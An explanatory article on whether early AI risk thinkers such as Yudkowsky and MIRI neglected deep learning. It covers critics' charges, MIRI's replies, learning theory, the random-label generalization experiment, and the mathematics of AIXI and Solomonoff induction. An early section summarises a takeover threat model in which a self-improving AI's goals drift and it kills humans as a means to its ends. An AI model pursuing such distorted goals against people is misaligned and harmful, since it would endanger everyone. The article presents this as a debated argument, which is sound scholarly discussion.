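# Machine learning theory and deep learning practice in early AI risk research

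## The charge that early AI risk thinkers neglected deep learning

From about 2000, a small group of researchers and writers argued that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. They made most of their arguments before deep learning, the method behind chatbots and image recognition, became the leading approach to AI between 2012 and 2015. Critics have since said that these early thinkers paid deep learning too little attention. Clara Collier renewed this criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review in the magazine Asterisk of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the group's best-known figures. The dispute matters because it affects how far arguments and research from before deep learning can be applied to the systems that engineers ended up building.

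### Who the early AI risk community was

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Collier recounts that he wanted to build a superintelligence at the time. He soon came to see the danger of superintelligence as the main issue and refocused the organisation on it. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Soares joined in 2014 and became its executive director a year later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public. Much of the discussion took place on the group blog Overcoming Bias and then on its successor, LessWrong. The group also had academic allies, such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. These people, up to about 2016, make up the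 early AI risk community.

Early AI risk thinkers had connections to the companies that built deep learning systems, though this does not show that they did deep learning research themselves. Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, the London company behind several of the landmarks below, to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025).

In Collier's summary, the argument starts from the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be better than people at AI research, so it could improve itself repeatedly until one system surpassed all of humanity (an "intelligence explosion"). The argument continues that whatever goals its makers had tried to give it would end up distorted beyond recognition, and that humans would die because keeping them alive would not be the most efficient way to reach those goals. Collier dates the main statements of this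 view to between 2005 and 2008. No step refers to a particular learning algorithm, which is why one side thinks the argument still holds and the other suspects that no evidence could change it.

### Neural networks, training and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, go into a first layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. In symbols, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable number and f is the nonlinear function. Without f, a stack of layers could do nothing that a single layer cannot, because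 a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The last layer produces the answers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog".

A new network's answers are useless because its weights start out random. Training improves them by gradient descent. Engineers give the network an example whose answer they know and measure the error E, the gap between the network's output and the right answer. For every weight w, they compute the derivative ∂E/∂w, which is how fast E would change if w changed slightly, and move the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The new w is the old w minus η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation finds all these derivatives in one sweep from the output layer back to the input. After a very large number of steps, the errors are small and, if training has gone well, the network also gives good answers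 on examples it was not trained on.

Deep learning applies this procedure to networks with many layers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. They are spread across its weights and are hard to recover. In Yudkowsky and Soares's words, modern AIs are "grown, not crafted".

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a separate idea that can be studied without neural networks. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without anyone supplying the right answers. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ somewhat below 1. What the agent adjusts can be a table that lists how good each action is in each situation, a neural network (the combination is called deep reinforcement learning), or, in theoretical work, something that no computer could ever run.

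Most of these ideas are old. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, in 1957, and backpropagation dates from the 1970s. The results that drew wide attention came much later. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, and won with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. DeepMind showed in 2013 that a network could learn to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning from the screen image and the score, and in February 2015 it published a version that had learned 49 of them. That October its program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, though the company announced the result only in January 2016. The charge of neglect is therefore rather different for 2015 than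 for 2008, because by 2015 anyone following AI had had three years to notice deep learning's success.

### The charge in its critics' words

Collier writes that the systems Yudkowsky described in his old posts were hand-coded, each with a bespoke design. Like mainstream researchers at the time, he "didn't think deep learning had much potential", and he stayed sceptical for years. She gives him credit for admitting the mistake, but objects that although the new book deals with deep neural networks at length, "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

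Collier anticipates the defence that superintelligence is dangerous however it is built, and asks why the book then spends so much time on how people build AI now. Its second chapter argues that because engineers grow AIs and nobody can write ethics into them by hand, their values will be strange and uncontrollable. Collier objects that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs. On her account, his concern at the time was that an AI's values would shift suddenly while it rapidly improved itself. If that older argument still holds, the methods used to build today's weaker systems are irrelevant, and the chapter on growing AIs adds nothing to the case. She thinks the facts about deep learning might even count against the book's conclusion, because the most capable current models learn from human writing and so absorb human values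 and habits of thought.

Collier criticizes a failure to update beliefs and does not complain that MIRI's researchers trained no networks in 2013. Other critics come closer to making that complaint.

In December 2025 MIRI appealed for donations on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. One commenter quoted Collier at length and asked for the explanation she had found missing, saying that MIRI should either explain why deep learning changes nothing or revise its arguments. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky understood the technology, and wrote that he had no "expertise, education, training, or research/engineering experience with deep learning". Elsewhere on the forum, the same commenter extended the charge to the whole field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The commenter wrote that people had formed most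 of the field's theories and thought experiments either before deep learning became popular around 2012 or before they themselves began to care about it.

A LessWrong discussion raised a more practical doubt about whether MIRI had ever been a place to gain "deep, hands-on technical understanding of AI systems". A commenter who had worked near machine learning, on and off, since the 1990s guessed that most of MIRI's intuitive knowledge of real AI began with the earliest GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The commenter also thought MIRI's papers from the 2010s had a "Cyc smell", referring to Cyc, a decades-long project to build intelligence out of logical rules and hand-entered facts, but said this impression came from reading abstracts. When another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for many years, the commenter accepted the correction but still found the papers a bit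 off.

### Did Yudkowsky back symbolic AI?

The Cyc remark is one of several claims that often accompany the neglect charge but are much weaker than it. Cyc is an example of symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine reasons from them by logic. Its traditional rival is connectionism, which uses neural networks. Ashok Goel says that connectionists are really committed to learning associations from data, whatever the algorithm, and that each camp likes to attack a caricature of the other. Many researchers belonged to neither camp. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, rejected both extremes in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991), where he described some colleagues who expected neural networks to overtake symbol manipulation quickly and others who thought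 symbols were the only viable approach.

Yudkowsky also belonged to neither camp in 2008. He published his post "Logical or Connectionist AI?" on 17 November of that year, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* (MinibearRex, 2012), a notice for a group re-reading of the old posts. Yudkowsky wrote in the original post that GOFAI systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected them to succeed.

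He was almost as critical of neural networks. The post correctly explains backpropagation, including the partial derivatives, so he clearly knew how training worked. But he attributed the excitement about networks to successful marketing and noted that they too had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that nothing in particular followed from this. He gave Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, as an example of a technique that fits on neither side. In reply to a comment he called himself "no fan of neurons". In a paper on global risk from the same period he raised a different objection, that networks are opaque and that the people who refined them had not been thinking about long-term safety. The claim about opacity is somewhat at odds with the post, where he called a neural network more open to analysis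 than a logic program whose symbols get their meaning from the person typing them in.

He seems to have doubted neural networks themselves, though some readers hold that he was mocking only the hype. Their reading has some support, since in the post he warns against judging any method by the camp it belongs to. But he also wrote that a standard network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and someone who expected networks to succeed would be unlikely to write that way so often. He more or less settled the question in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he said that GPT-4 had gone past the point he thought its kind of network would reach and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

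The EA Forum critic also alleged that Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI the likelier path around 2015 or 2016, after the evidence had changed. The only source was the critic's memory of a conversation in a Facebook group, and in other comments the critic put the date as late as 2017. According to a very similar recollection posted on LessWrong in 2023, Yudkowsky called deep learning's success a reason to revise one's views but did not consider deep learning "the royal road" to general AI. The poster remembered the part about symbolic AI less clearly than the rest. On 18 January 2026, the EA Forum critic added a correction to several of the comments. The critic had found the old Facebook exchanges, admitted to having "misremembered some important details", and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

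That leaves almost no support for the claim about symbolic AI. The confusion may come partly from treating all the alternatives to deep learning as one approach. Someone who doubted deep learning in 2015 could have been hopeful about probabilistic programming, evolutionary methods or several other approaches that have little to do with hand-written logic.

### Bad forecasts are a separate complaint

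Yudkowsky's scepticism about networks was a forecasting error, and critics often include it in a longer list of his errors. The best-known list appeared in a 2022 EA Forum post about how far people should defer to him. Its author faulted him for habitually making dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade, and later he was very confident in a very fast jump to superhuman AI. The author described the examples as cherry-picked and later wished the post had explained more clearly how the list came about. The post is evidence about Yudkowsky's calibration, but it is a poor citation for the claim that the community skipped research on deep learning, because a person can misjudge a technique and still study it, or expect it to succeed and never train a network.

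The two complaints are related. Low expectations of neural networks would help explain why someone did little work on them, and at least one LessWrong commenter has read MIRI's choices this way, calling them a missed opportunity. But showing that neglect happened, rather than explaining why it might have, requires looking at who worked on what.

### MIRI's short reply

People at MIRI reply that their argument never depended on the architecture. A MIRI employee told the EA Forum critic that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky, who had only tentative guesses about which methods would work. The employee compared the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win, even though they can't predict its moves. On this view, deep learning only makes the problem worse, because Yudkowsky had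 argued that alignment would be hard even if builders understood every part of the machine, and they now understand much less than that.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives the same answer to Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms replies "Yes! Exactly!" to the suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares would call the dynamics of superintelligence independent of any architecture. Harms says the book discusses current systems partly because general readers know ChatGPT, and partly because those systems show what tools researchers have for aligning an AI and how little they understand of what goes on inside one. Harms also disputes Collier's history. As Harms remembers it, people worried that nobody knew how to write down the right values or set up a process that would arrive at them, as well as that values would shift during self-improvement.

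Harms does report one change. Yudkowsky used to stress that an AI with almost the right values, missing only one or two, could still ruin the future. The book emphasizes this less because he thinks current methods are too crude to come that close. So deep learning changed the argument somewhat, but not its conclusion.

Collier replied in the comments. She withdrew her claim that the book's case rests on a full intelligence explosion, but maintained that the case needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Without such a break, she argued, lessons from the failures of present models should be of some use against later ones. Harms agrees that they would help, but not that they would be enough. The two sides have a real disagreement about how much anyone can learn about a superintelligence by studying existing networks.

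The reply is at least consistent as a defence of MIRI's conclusions, but it is weaker as a defence of its research. MIRI describes its main focus until about 2022 as technical work to make it possible to build such AIs without catastrophe. The employee who called architecture unimportant made an exception "insofar as some particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible at all", and most of the work of an organisation looking for a reliable method falls under that exception.

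Defenders of the wider community also point to its machine learning research, which includes papers on AIXI (Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which would need unlimited computation), on agents that learn from reward, and on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. This work is evidence against the claim that these researchers ignored machine learning altogether. But little of it involved training or examining a neural network, and it is an open question whether it answers the charge that they neglected deep learning.

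## What counts as engaging with machine learning

People who write essays about neural networks, prove theorems about perfect learners or train networks to play Atari games can all truthfully say they have worked on machine learning, but they have done very different things. Much of the dispute over whether early AI risk research neglected machine learning comes from treating these activities as interchangeable.

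### Five kinds of engagement

The easiest way to engage with machine learning is to comment on it, by explaining, judging or forecasting a technique without adding any new result. Yudkowsky's 2008 post on logical and connectionist AI is an example. Commentary shows little more than that the writer was paying attention.

Work on idealized learners is mathematics. A theorist defines an agent that learns and acts optimally by some standard, usually with unlimited computing power, and then proves what it would do. Nobody can run AIXI, the best-known example, so theorists can't discover anything unexpected about it by experiment.

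Statistical learning theory is mathematics too, but it deals with learners given a limited sample of data. Its central question is how well a learner that fits the sample will do on new cases.

Other researchers run learning algorithms that are not neural networks, such as decision trees or tabular reinforcement learning. They write code, collect results and sometimes find that they were wrong.

Hands-on work means training neural networks or running experiments on trained ones. Experiments on other people's networks count, because a researcher can learn a lot by giving a trained network unusual inputs or measuring what its units respond to.

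These categories describe work rather than people, since one researcher may do several kinds of work in a year. A single paper may also contain more than one kind. The order is not a ranking, because a good theorem can be worth more than a careless experiment.

### Two kinds of learning theory

Statistical learning theory and the theory of idealized agents are easy to confuse, but they rest on different assumptions and guarantee different things.

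Statistical learning theorists start with a set H of candidate functions, which they call hypotheses, and a sample of n examples. Training picks the hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample. The danger is overfitting, where that hypothesis matches accidents of the sample and does badly elsewhere. If H is finite and every error counts between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error of every hypothesis in H lies within

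√[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

of its error on the sample. With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.03. The theorist doesn't have to assume that H contains a perfect hypothesis. But the examples must be independent of one another and come from the same source as the later cases.

Theorists of idealized agents make different assumptions. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a short proof, adapted from Hutter, of a basic result about a learner that starts with a weighted set of possible environments and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. If the true environment is in the set with starting weight w, the expected sum of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, over the whole future, is at most −ln w. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9. The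 examples don't have to be independent, and the environment may even react to what the agent does, but the set must contain the true environment or something close to it. AIXI meets that condition for computable worlds by including every computable environment, which is why its predictions can't be computed.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Someone could know everything about AIXI and have no idea how many labelled photographs a classifier needs.

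Jessica Taylor, who was working for MIRI in 2015 while taking a master's degree in AI, used statistical learning theory to study a safety question, whether a machine could learn a moral concept from examples. The guarantee above helps little here, because a powerful AI would meet situations unlike those in its training. She then considered online learning, in which the learner guesses, sees the right answer and guesses again. For some sets of hypotheses, its errors over T rounds exceed those of the best hypothesis by no more than a multiple of √T, even if an adversary chooses the cases. But nobody knows when the errors will occur, and one could affect the most important decision.

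Taylor's third option was active learning, in which the learner looks for a case that splits the remaining hypotheses in half and asks a person about it. Twenty such questions can narrow a million hypotheses to one, but some sets of hypotheses have no such questions. If the right hypothesis has many rivals, and each disagrees with it about a different single case, every question eliminates at most one rival. Taylor thought this could happen with a set of computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. So the two subjects overlap in places, and her analysis is work on machine learning, though it involves no neural network.

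Some later researchers have tried to connect deep learning to idealized models of learning. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* sketches an argument, "with a lot of hand waving", that fitting a big function to data by gradient descent may amount to a version of Solomonoff induction that needs less compute. If something like this is right, the early work on idealized learners was closer to deep learning than it looked. Even then, a 2010 theorem about AIXI wouldn't be a study of neural networks, because establishing the connection is separate research.

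### The random-label experiment

The simple bound above is useless for deep networks, even though they are learners that fit a sample and one might expect statistical learning theory to cover them, making work on it indirect work on deep learning. For an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each and a training set of 50,000 pictures, H has about 2 to the power of 53 million members. The formula then allows a gap of about 19, although no gap can be larger than 1.

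Theorists had better tools than counting hypotheses. One of them, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of hypotheses can fit pure noise. The theorist labels each example +1 or −1 by a coin flip, finds the hypothesis that matches the flips best, and averages the result over all possible flips:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are the examples and the σᵢ are the coin flips. A low value means that H is too simple to fit noise, so a good fit to real labels is a sign of a real pattern. When the value is near 1, H can fit anything and the bound is trivial.

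Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, more or less ran this test on standard networks. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained as usual. A version of Google's Inception network with the 1,649,402 weights of the example above fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy, but scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels scored between 86% and 89% on test pictures, depending on the settings. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. Networks could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, with a thousand categories and about a million random labels, a larger Inception model reached 95.20% accuracy on its training set.

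Rademacher complexity is a property of the set of hypotheses, which is the same in both runs, so it can't explain why only one run generalized. Zhang and colleagues made the same objection to VC dimension, another measure of a set's capacity, and to uniform stability, which measures how much a learning algorithm's output depends on any single example and doesn't take the labels into account.

Regularization, which covers methods of discouraging overfitting such as a penalty on large weights, clearly wasn't the main reason that networks generalized. Inception still scored 85.75% on real test pictures after the researchers switched off both the weight penalty and the random cropping of training images. The evidence wasn't completely uniform, since one other network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when the weight penalty was on.

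*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this puzzle, observing that deep learning has no simple class of models "yet generalizes well".

It would be unfair to accuse the early AI risk community of neglect for lacking a theory of deep networks, because the specialists' own statistical learning theory could not explain in 2014 why those networks worked. But training networks showed researchers how badly that theory failed. Zhang and colleagues mention that Neyshabur and colleagues had already argued from experiments in 2014 that a network's size is not the main limit on what it can fit. So neither kind of learning theory could replace hands-on work.

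### The two charges, stated exactly

The weaker charge against the early AI risk community is that none of its writing and research before some cut-off date dealt with machine learning in any of the five ways. The stronger charge is that almost none of it involved training or studying deep neural networks.

The weaker charge is that the community ignored machine learning altogether. It is weaker in that it is much easier to refute, since one theorem about a reinforcement learner is enough. But logically it claims more than the stronger charge, because a community that ignored machine learning can't have worked on neural networks.

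A theorem in machine learning theory does not answer the stronger charge, that almost none of the community's work involved deep networks. Ten more such theorems might even weaken the defense slightly, since they would add to the total without adding any work on deep networks. To refute the charge, a defender has to cite enough work on deep networks to make "almost none" false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community wrote 200 papers and three of them involved deep networks. A critic could accept all three and still repeat the charge, because they make up only 1.5% of the total.

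Critics sometimes make a third claim, that nobody in the community ever trained a neural network. A single counterexample would refute it, but that would only correct an exaggeration, because the critics' argument doesn't depend on this claim.

| Kind of work | Example | Does it refute the weaker charge? | Does it count against the stronger charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Yudkowsky's 2008 post | Yes, if "ignored" means "paid no attention to" | No |
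| Idealized learners | A theorem about AIXI | Yes | No |
| Statistical learning theory | Taylor's analysis of learning concepts | Yes | Only if the result is about deep networks |
| Other learning algorithms | A tree-based program that plays Pac-Man | Yes | No |
| Hands-on work | Training a deep network to play Atari games | Yes | Yes, but one case is not enough |

### An AIXI program that played Pac-Man

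The program in the table comes from Veness and colleagues and is probably the best example for arguing that AIXI research was practical. AIXI considers every computable environment, which no real program can do, so they used a set of prediction suffix trees instead. Each tree uses the most recent bits of the agent's history, up to 96 in most of the experiments, to assign a probability to the next bit. The agent mixes the predictions of all the trees, giving simpler trees more weight. AIXI would also examine every possible future before acting, but the program samples only some of them. It typically runs 500 simulations before each move, with more of them on the moves that look promising.

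Veness and colleagues tested it on nine small problems, including noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker. The largest was a Pac-Man game in which the agent could not see the maze. At each step it received 16 bits indicating adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food and whether a power pill was active. Without being given the rules, it learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to flee from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

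The program by Veness and colleagues is machine learning by any definition, and it ran on an ordinary workstation. But it contains no neural network, so it is not evidence against the stronger charge. It also would not have taught its users much about neural networks, since Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to expect it to cope with real images or audio, the areas where deep learning had its first great successes.

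Hutter and his co-authors wrote the paper as academic reinforcement learning researchers trying to build a better general learner. A defender of the early AI risk community can cite it as the community's work only by counting Hutter or a co-author as a member or ally.

### A theorist with practical training

Taylor is a harder case, because she had studied practical machine learning and did theory for MIRI. Her account of this comes from an argument about a forum for technical research that MIRI launched on 18 March 2015 (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The forum's rules listed advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning as off-topic. In the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*, one commenter was appalled by this and told the organisers to enjoy their "ivory tower".

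Taylor replied that the rule excluded less than the commenter thought. A post arguing that deep learning could or could not learn human values would "definitely be on topic", while a report on how well deep networks did at standard tasks would not. She added that her experience with practical machine learning and probabilistic programming systems informed a substantial part of her work at MIRI. In probabilistic programming, a researcher writes a probability model as a program and the computer calculates what the data imply.

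In her plans, researchers could first design a safe AI around Solomonoff induction, and then ask whether a practical algorithm such as deep learning predicted well enough to replace it. She compared this to separating interface from implementation in software. A programmer can use a component that meets a specification without knowing how it works, and a safety researcher could treat a learning algorithm the same way.

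The commenter thought this was hopeless because real AI systems looked like a jumble of special techniques and nothing like AIXI, so time spent on AIXI was probably "completely wasted". The commenter argued that theory and practice usually advance together in engineering, and that MIRI could start with something like a recommendation engine that respected its makers' values and did not show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Taylor thought a small demonstration like that might also be on topic. She cited Alan Turing as someone who had worked out the theory before general computers existed, and others replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine a century earlier for practical purposes.

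Taylor's case refutes the weaker charge, because she was studying practical machine learning and using it in her work for MIRI. It barely weakens the stronger charge, because she did not mention training neural networks, and in her plan a network was a component that someone might add later without needing to examine its internal workings. The forum rule is weak evidence either way, because a research group can keep a topic off one website and still work on it elsewhere.

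### Networks trained for other reasons

A member of the community might have trained a deep network for a thesis or an employer, with no thought of safety. The stronger charge, as worded, covers work done for any purpose, so this counts as an exception to it. The example is quite relevant to the complaint that these people didn't understand the technology, but almost irrelevant to the complaint that their safety research left out deep learning, because the network had no part in that research.

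People can also study ordinary machine learning because they are worried about AI risk. David Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that he went into AI largely because he worried about human extinction, and that he began in late 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, which taught ordinary deep learning. His later work with these methods would count as hands-on whether or not it had "safety" in the title.

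Theorems about neural networks are also hard to classify. Besides running experiments, Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n examples of d numbers each. The proof requires no training, so it isn't hands-on work. But the stronger charge covers studying deep networks as well as training them, and such work should count in the defence's favour because proving theorems about these networks is a way of studying them.

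A theorem about learners in general should not count as engaging with machine learning. One LessWrong commenter who was working on statistical learning theory defended MIRI's choice of problems and described that approach as "completely compatible" with neural networks. That may well be true, but researchers can't learn anything specific to neural networks from a result that holds for every learner.

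### Engineering and Philosophy

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to thinking about the risks of machine learning, Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems in the limit and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out. Steinhardt leaned towards Engineering, but he thought most machine learning researchers underrated Philosophy. He also thought that people who took the Philosophy approach underrated data.

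The early AI risk community roughly fits Steinhardt's Philosophy category in temperament, and its critics fit Engineering, but he sorted people by where they get their predictions about risk, whereas the stronger neglect charge concerns what they worked on. Someone can worry about Facebook's recommendations, one of Steinhardt's own examples of an Engineering concern, without ever training a network, while training a network to test a thought experiment about deception is hands-on work on a Philosophy question. Veness and colleagues are hard to place in either category because they started from an ideal that no computer can run and reported running times for an approximation of it.

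So a critic needs to show more than that the community reasoned from thought experiments, and a defender can't answer the stronger charge by showing that thought experiments are useful.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Defenders can naturally object that the critics have changed their standard. Critics said that the community ignored machine learning, and after defenders produced papers on machine learning, critics said that only neural networks count. The complaint would be fair if one person had made both claims in one argument.

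The recent critics were talking about deep learning from the start, so a theorem about AIXI would not answer their criticism. Collier and the EA Forum critic both used the term. A LessWrong commenter faulted MIRI for hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy, and said it had ignored early deep learning and neuroscience.

The objection has some merit for 2015. The commenter who was appalled by MIRI's forum rules complained that they excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning in general, and gave the example of OpenCog, a design for general AI that is not primarily a deep learning system. That critic wanted contact with working systems of any sort, and the Pac-Man program would have been at least a partial answer. Defenders who answer this broader complaint are therefore responding to something critics really said, and they go wrong only when they offer the same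 answer to Collier.

### Whose work counts, and by what date?

The size of D depends on where one draws the boundary of the community. A narrow boundary around MIRI's staff leaves out the academic allies, who were the most likely to have used ordinary machine learning. A wide one might include the founders of DeepMind because of their early link with Yudkowsky. The Atari network would then count as the community's own achievement, and the stronger charge would fail. Neither boundary is absurd, but it is cheating to choose one after looking up who trained networks, as it is to count someone as a member for the famous arguments and an outsider for the experiments, or the reverse.

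The choice of cut-off date causes similar trouble. MIRI (2016) announced in its August newsletter that half of its research team would now work on a new machine learning agenda, while the other half continued with the older, more theoretical one. This change falls outside the period if the cut-off is the end of 2015, but inside it if the cut-off is a year later. Including it would not settle much, because the new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), surveys eight areas of research on learning systems, which is still some way from running experiments. The timing also slightly weakens the defence, since MIRI was presumably giving machine learning less attention before it assigned half its team to the subject.

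Any cutoff date will also split some projects. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported a $227,212 grant to Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, in collaboration with Taylor, for algorithms that learn people's preferences from their behaviour. The money arrived before 2016, but the work would take longer. The choice of unit also matters. MIRI's own grant from the same funder was only slightly larger, at $250,000 over three years. Measured by funding, learning from behaviour was therefore a large share of the community's new work that summer, though it might be hardly noticeable in a count of papers up to the end of 2015.

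The claim of "almost no" engagement also needs a standard of comparison. A few exceptions alone can't refute a claim about proportion, but a critic who makes one should say what share would have been enough. One reasonable standard is deep learning's share of all AI research at the time. By that standard, the stronger charge is not very serious for 2008, when most mainstream researchers also expected little from neural networks. It is more serious for 2015, three years after the ImageNet result, when a group studying the future of AI with almost no work on deep learning would have been unusual.

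## Idealized Bayesian and reinforcement learners

Much of the early AI risk community's mathematical work on learning concerned AIXI and its variants. Marcus Hutter defined AIXI around 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which supplies beliefs about an unknown world, with decision theory, which uses those beliefs to choose actions. Because AIXI has an exact definition, people who worried about extremely capable agents could work out what one would do before anyone knew how to build it.

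### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff wanted a rule for predicting the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from an unknown source. Most of the rule is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When a bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that hypothesis gave the bit, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

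Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to consider or what priors to give them. Even equal priors are not neutral, because they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), illustrates this with a coin. Someone who lists "biased towards heads", "biased towards tails" and "fair" gives "fair" a probability of 1/3, while someone who lists only "biased" and "fair" gives it 1/2.

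Solomonoff's solution was to count every computer program as a hypothesis and to give short programs more weight. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and suppose that someone writes its program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer prints something beginning with x:

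ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 0 is then ξ(x0)/ξ(x), where x0 is x followed by a 0. Each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed the other bit, and the forecast is a weighted average over the remaining programs.

A program may also compute probabilities instead of definite bits. Its prior weight is then 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same job. The two versions of the prior agree to within a constant factor.

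The bound on a Bayesian learner's total squared error applies here because the true hypothesis is on the list. If the bits come from a computable probability distribution μ with complexity K(μ), the prior weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), and Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors add up to at most ½·ln 2·K(μ). That is about 4.2 for a 12-bit hypothesis and 347 for a 1,000-bit one. Since the sum stays finite over infinitely many predictions, the expected squared errors must shrink towards zero.

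No program can compute ξ, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running ever will. No computable substitute works on every computable sequence either. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and print the opposite of each forecast, so that the predictor gets every bit wrong. Legg concluded that practical work should aim at sequences that a computer could generate with limited resources, though he considered it an open problem how best to describe them.

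### How AIXI chooses an action

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. That is enough for forecasting the planets, but a chess player's moves change what happens next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore described an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. An environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Up to differences of notation, AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

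aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would print the percepts x₁ to xₘ if the agent performed the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(q) is again the length of the program. The percepts and actions before cycle k are the ones that occurred, so programs that contradict the agent's experience contribute nothing. The sum therefore gives a weight for one possible future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, up to a final cycle m called the horizon.

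Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might send, and each max selects the best action available at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees xₖ before choosing aₖ₊₁. The argmax at the far left returns the best action, whereas a max would return that action's value. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs and has no separate learning rule.

Even with the weights supplied, the planning would be infeasible. Planning 20 cycles ahead with two possible actions and two possible percepts requires evaluating 4²⁰ futures, or about a trillion. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time is of the order t·2^l, which makes it impractical for programs of any interesting length.

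### A small example

Suppose that only two hypotheses about the environment are left, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their prior weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so the shorter one is initially four times as probable, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.2. The agent can choose action A, which gives a reward of 10 if the 10-bit hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, or action B, which gives a reward of 6 if the 12-bit hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. Without any evidence, it would choose A, because A's expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B's is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

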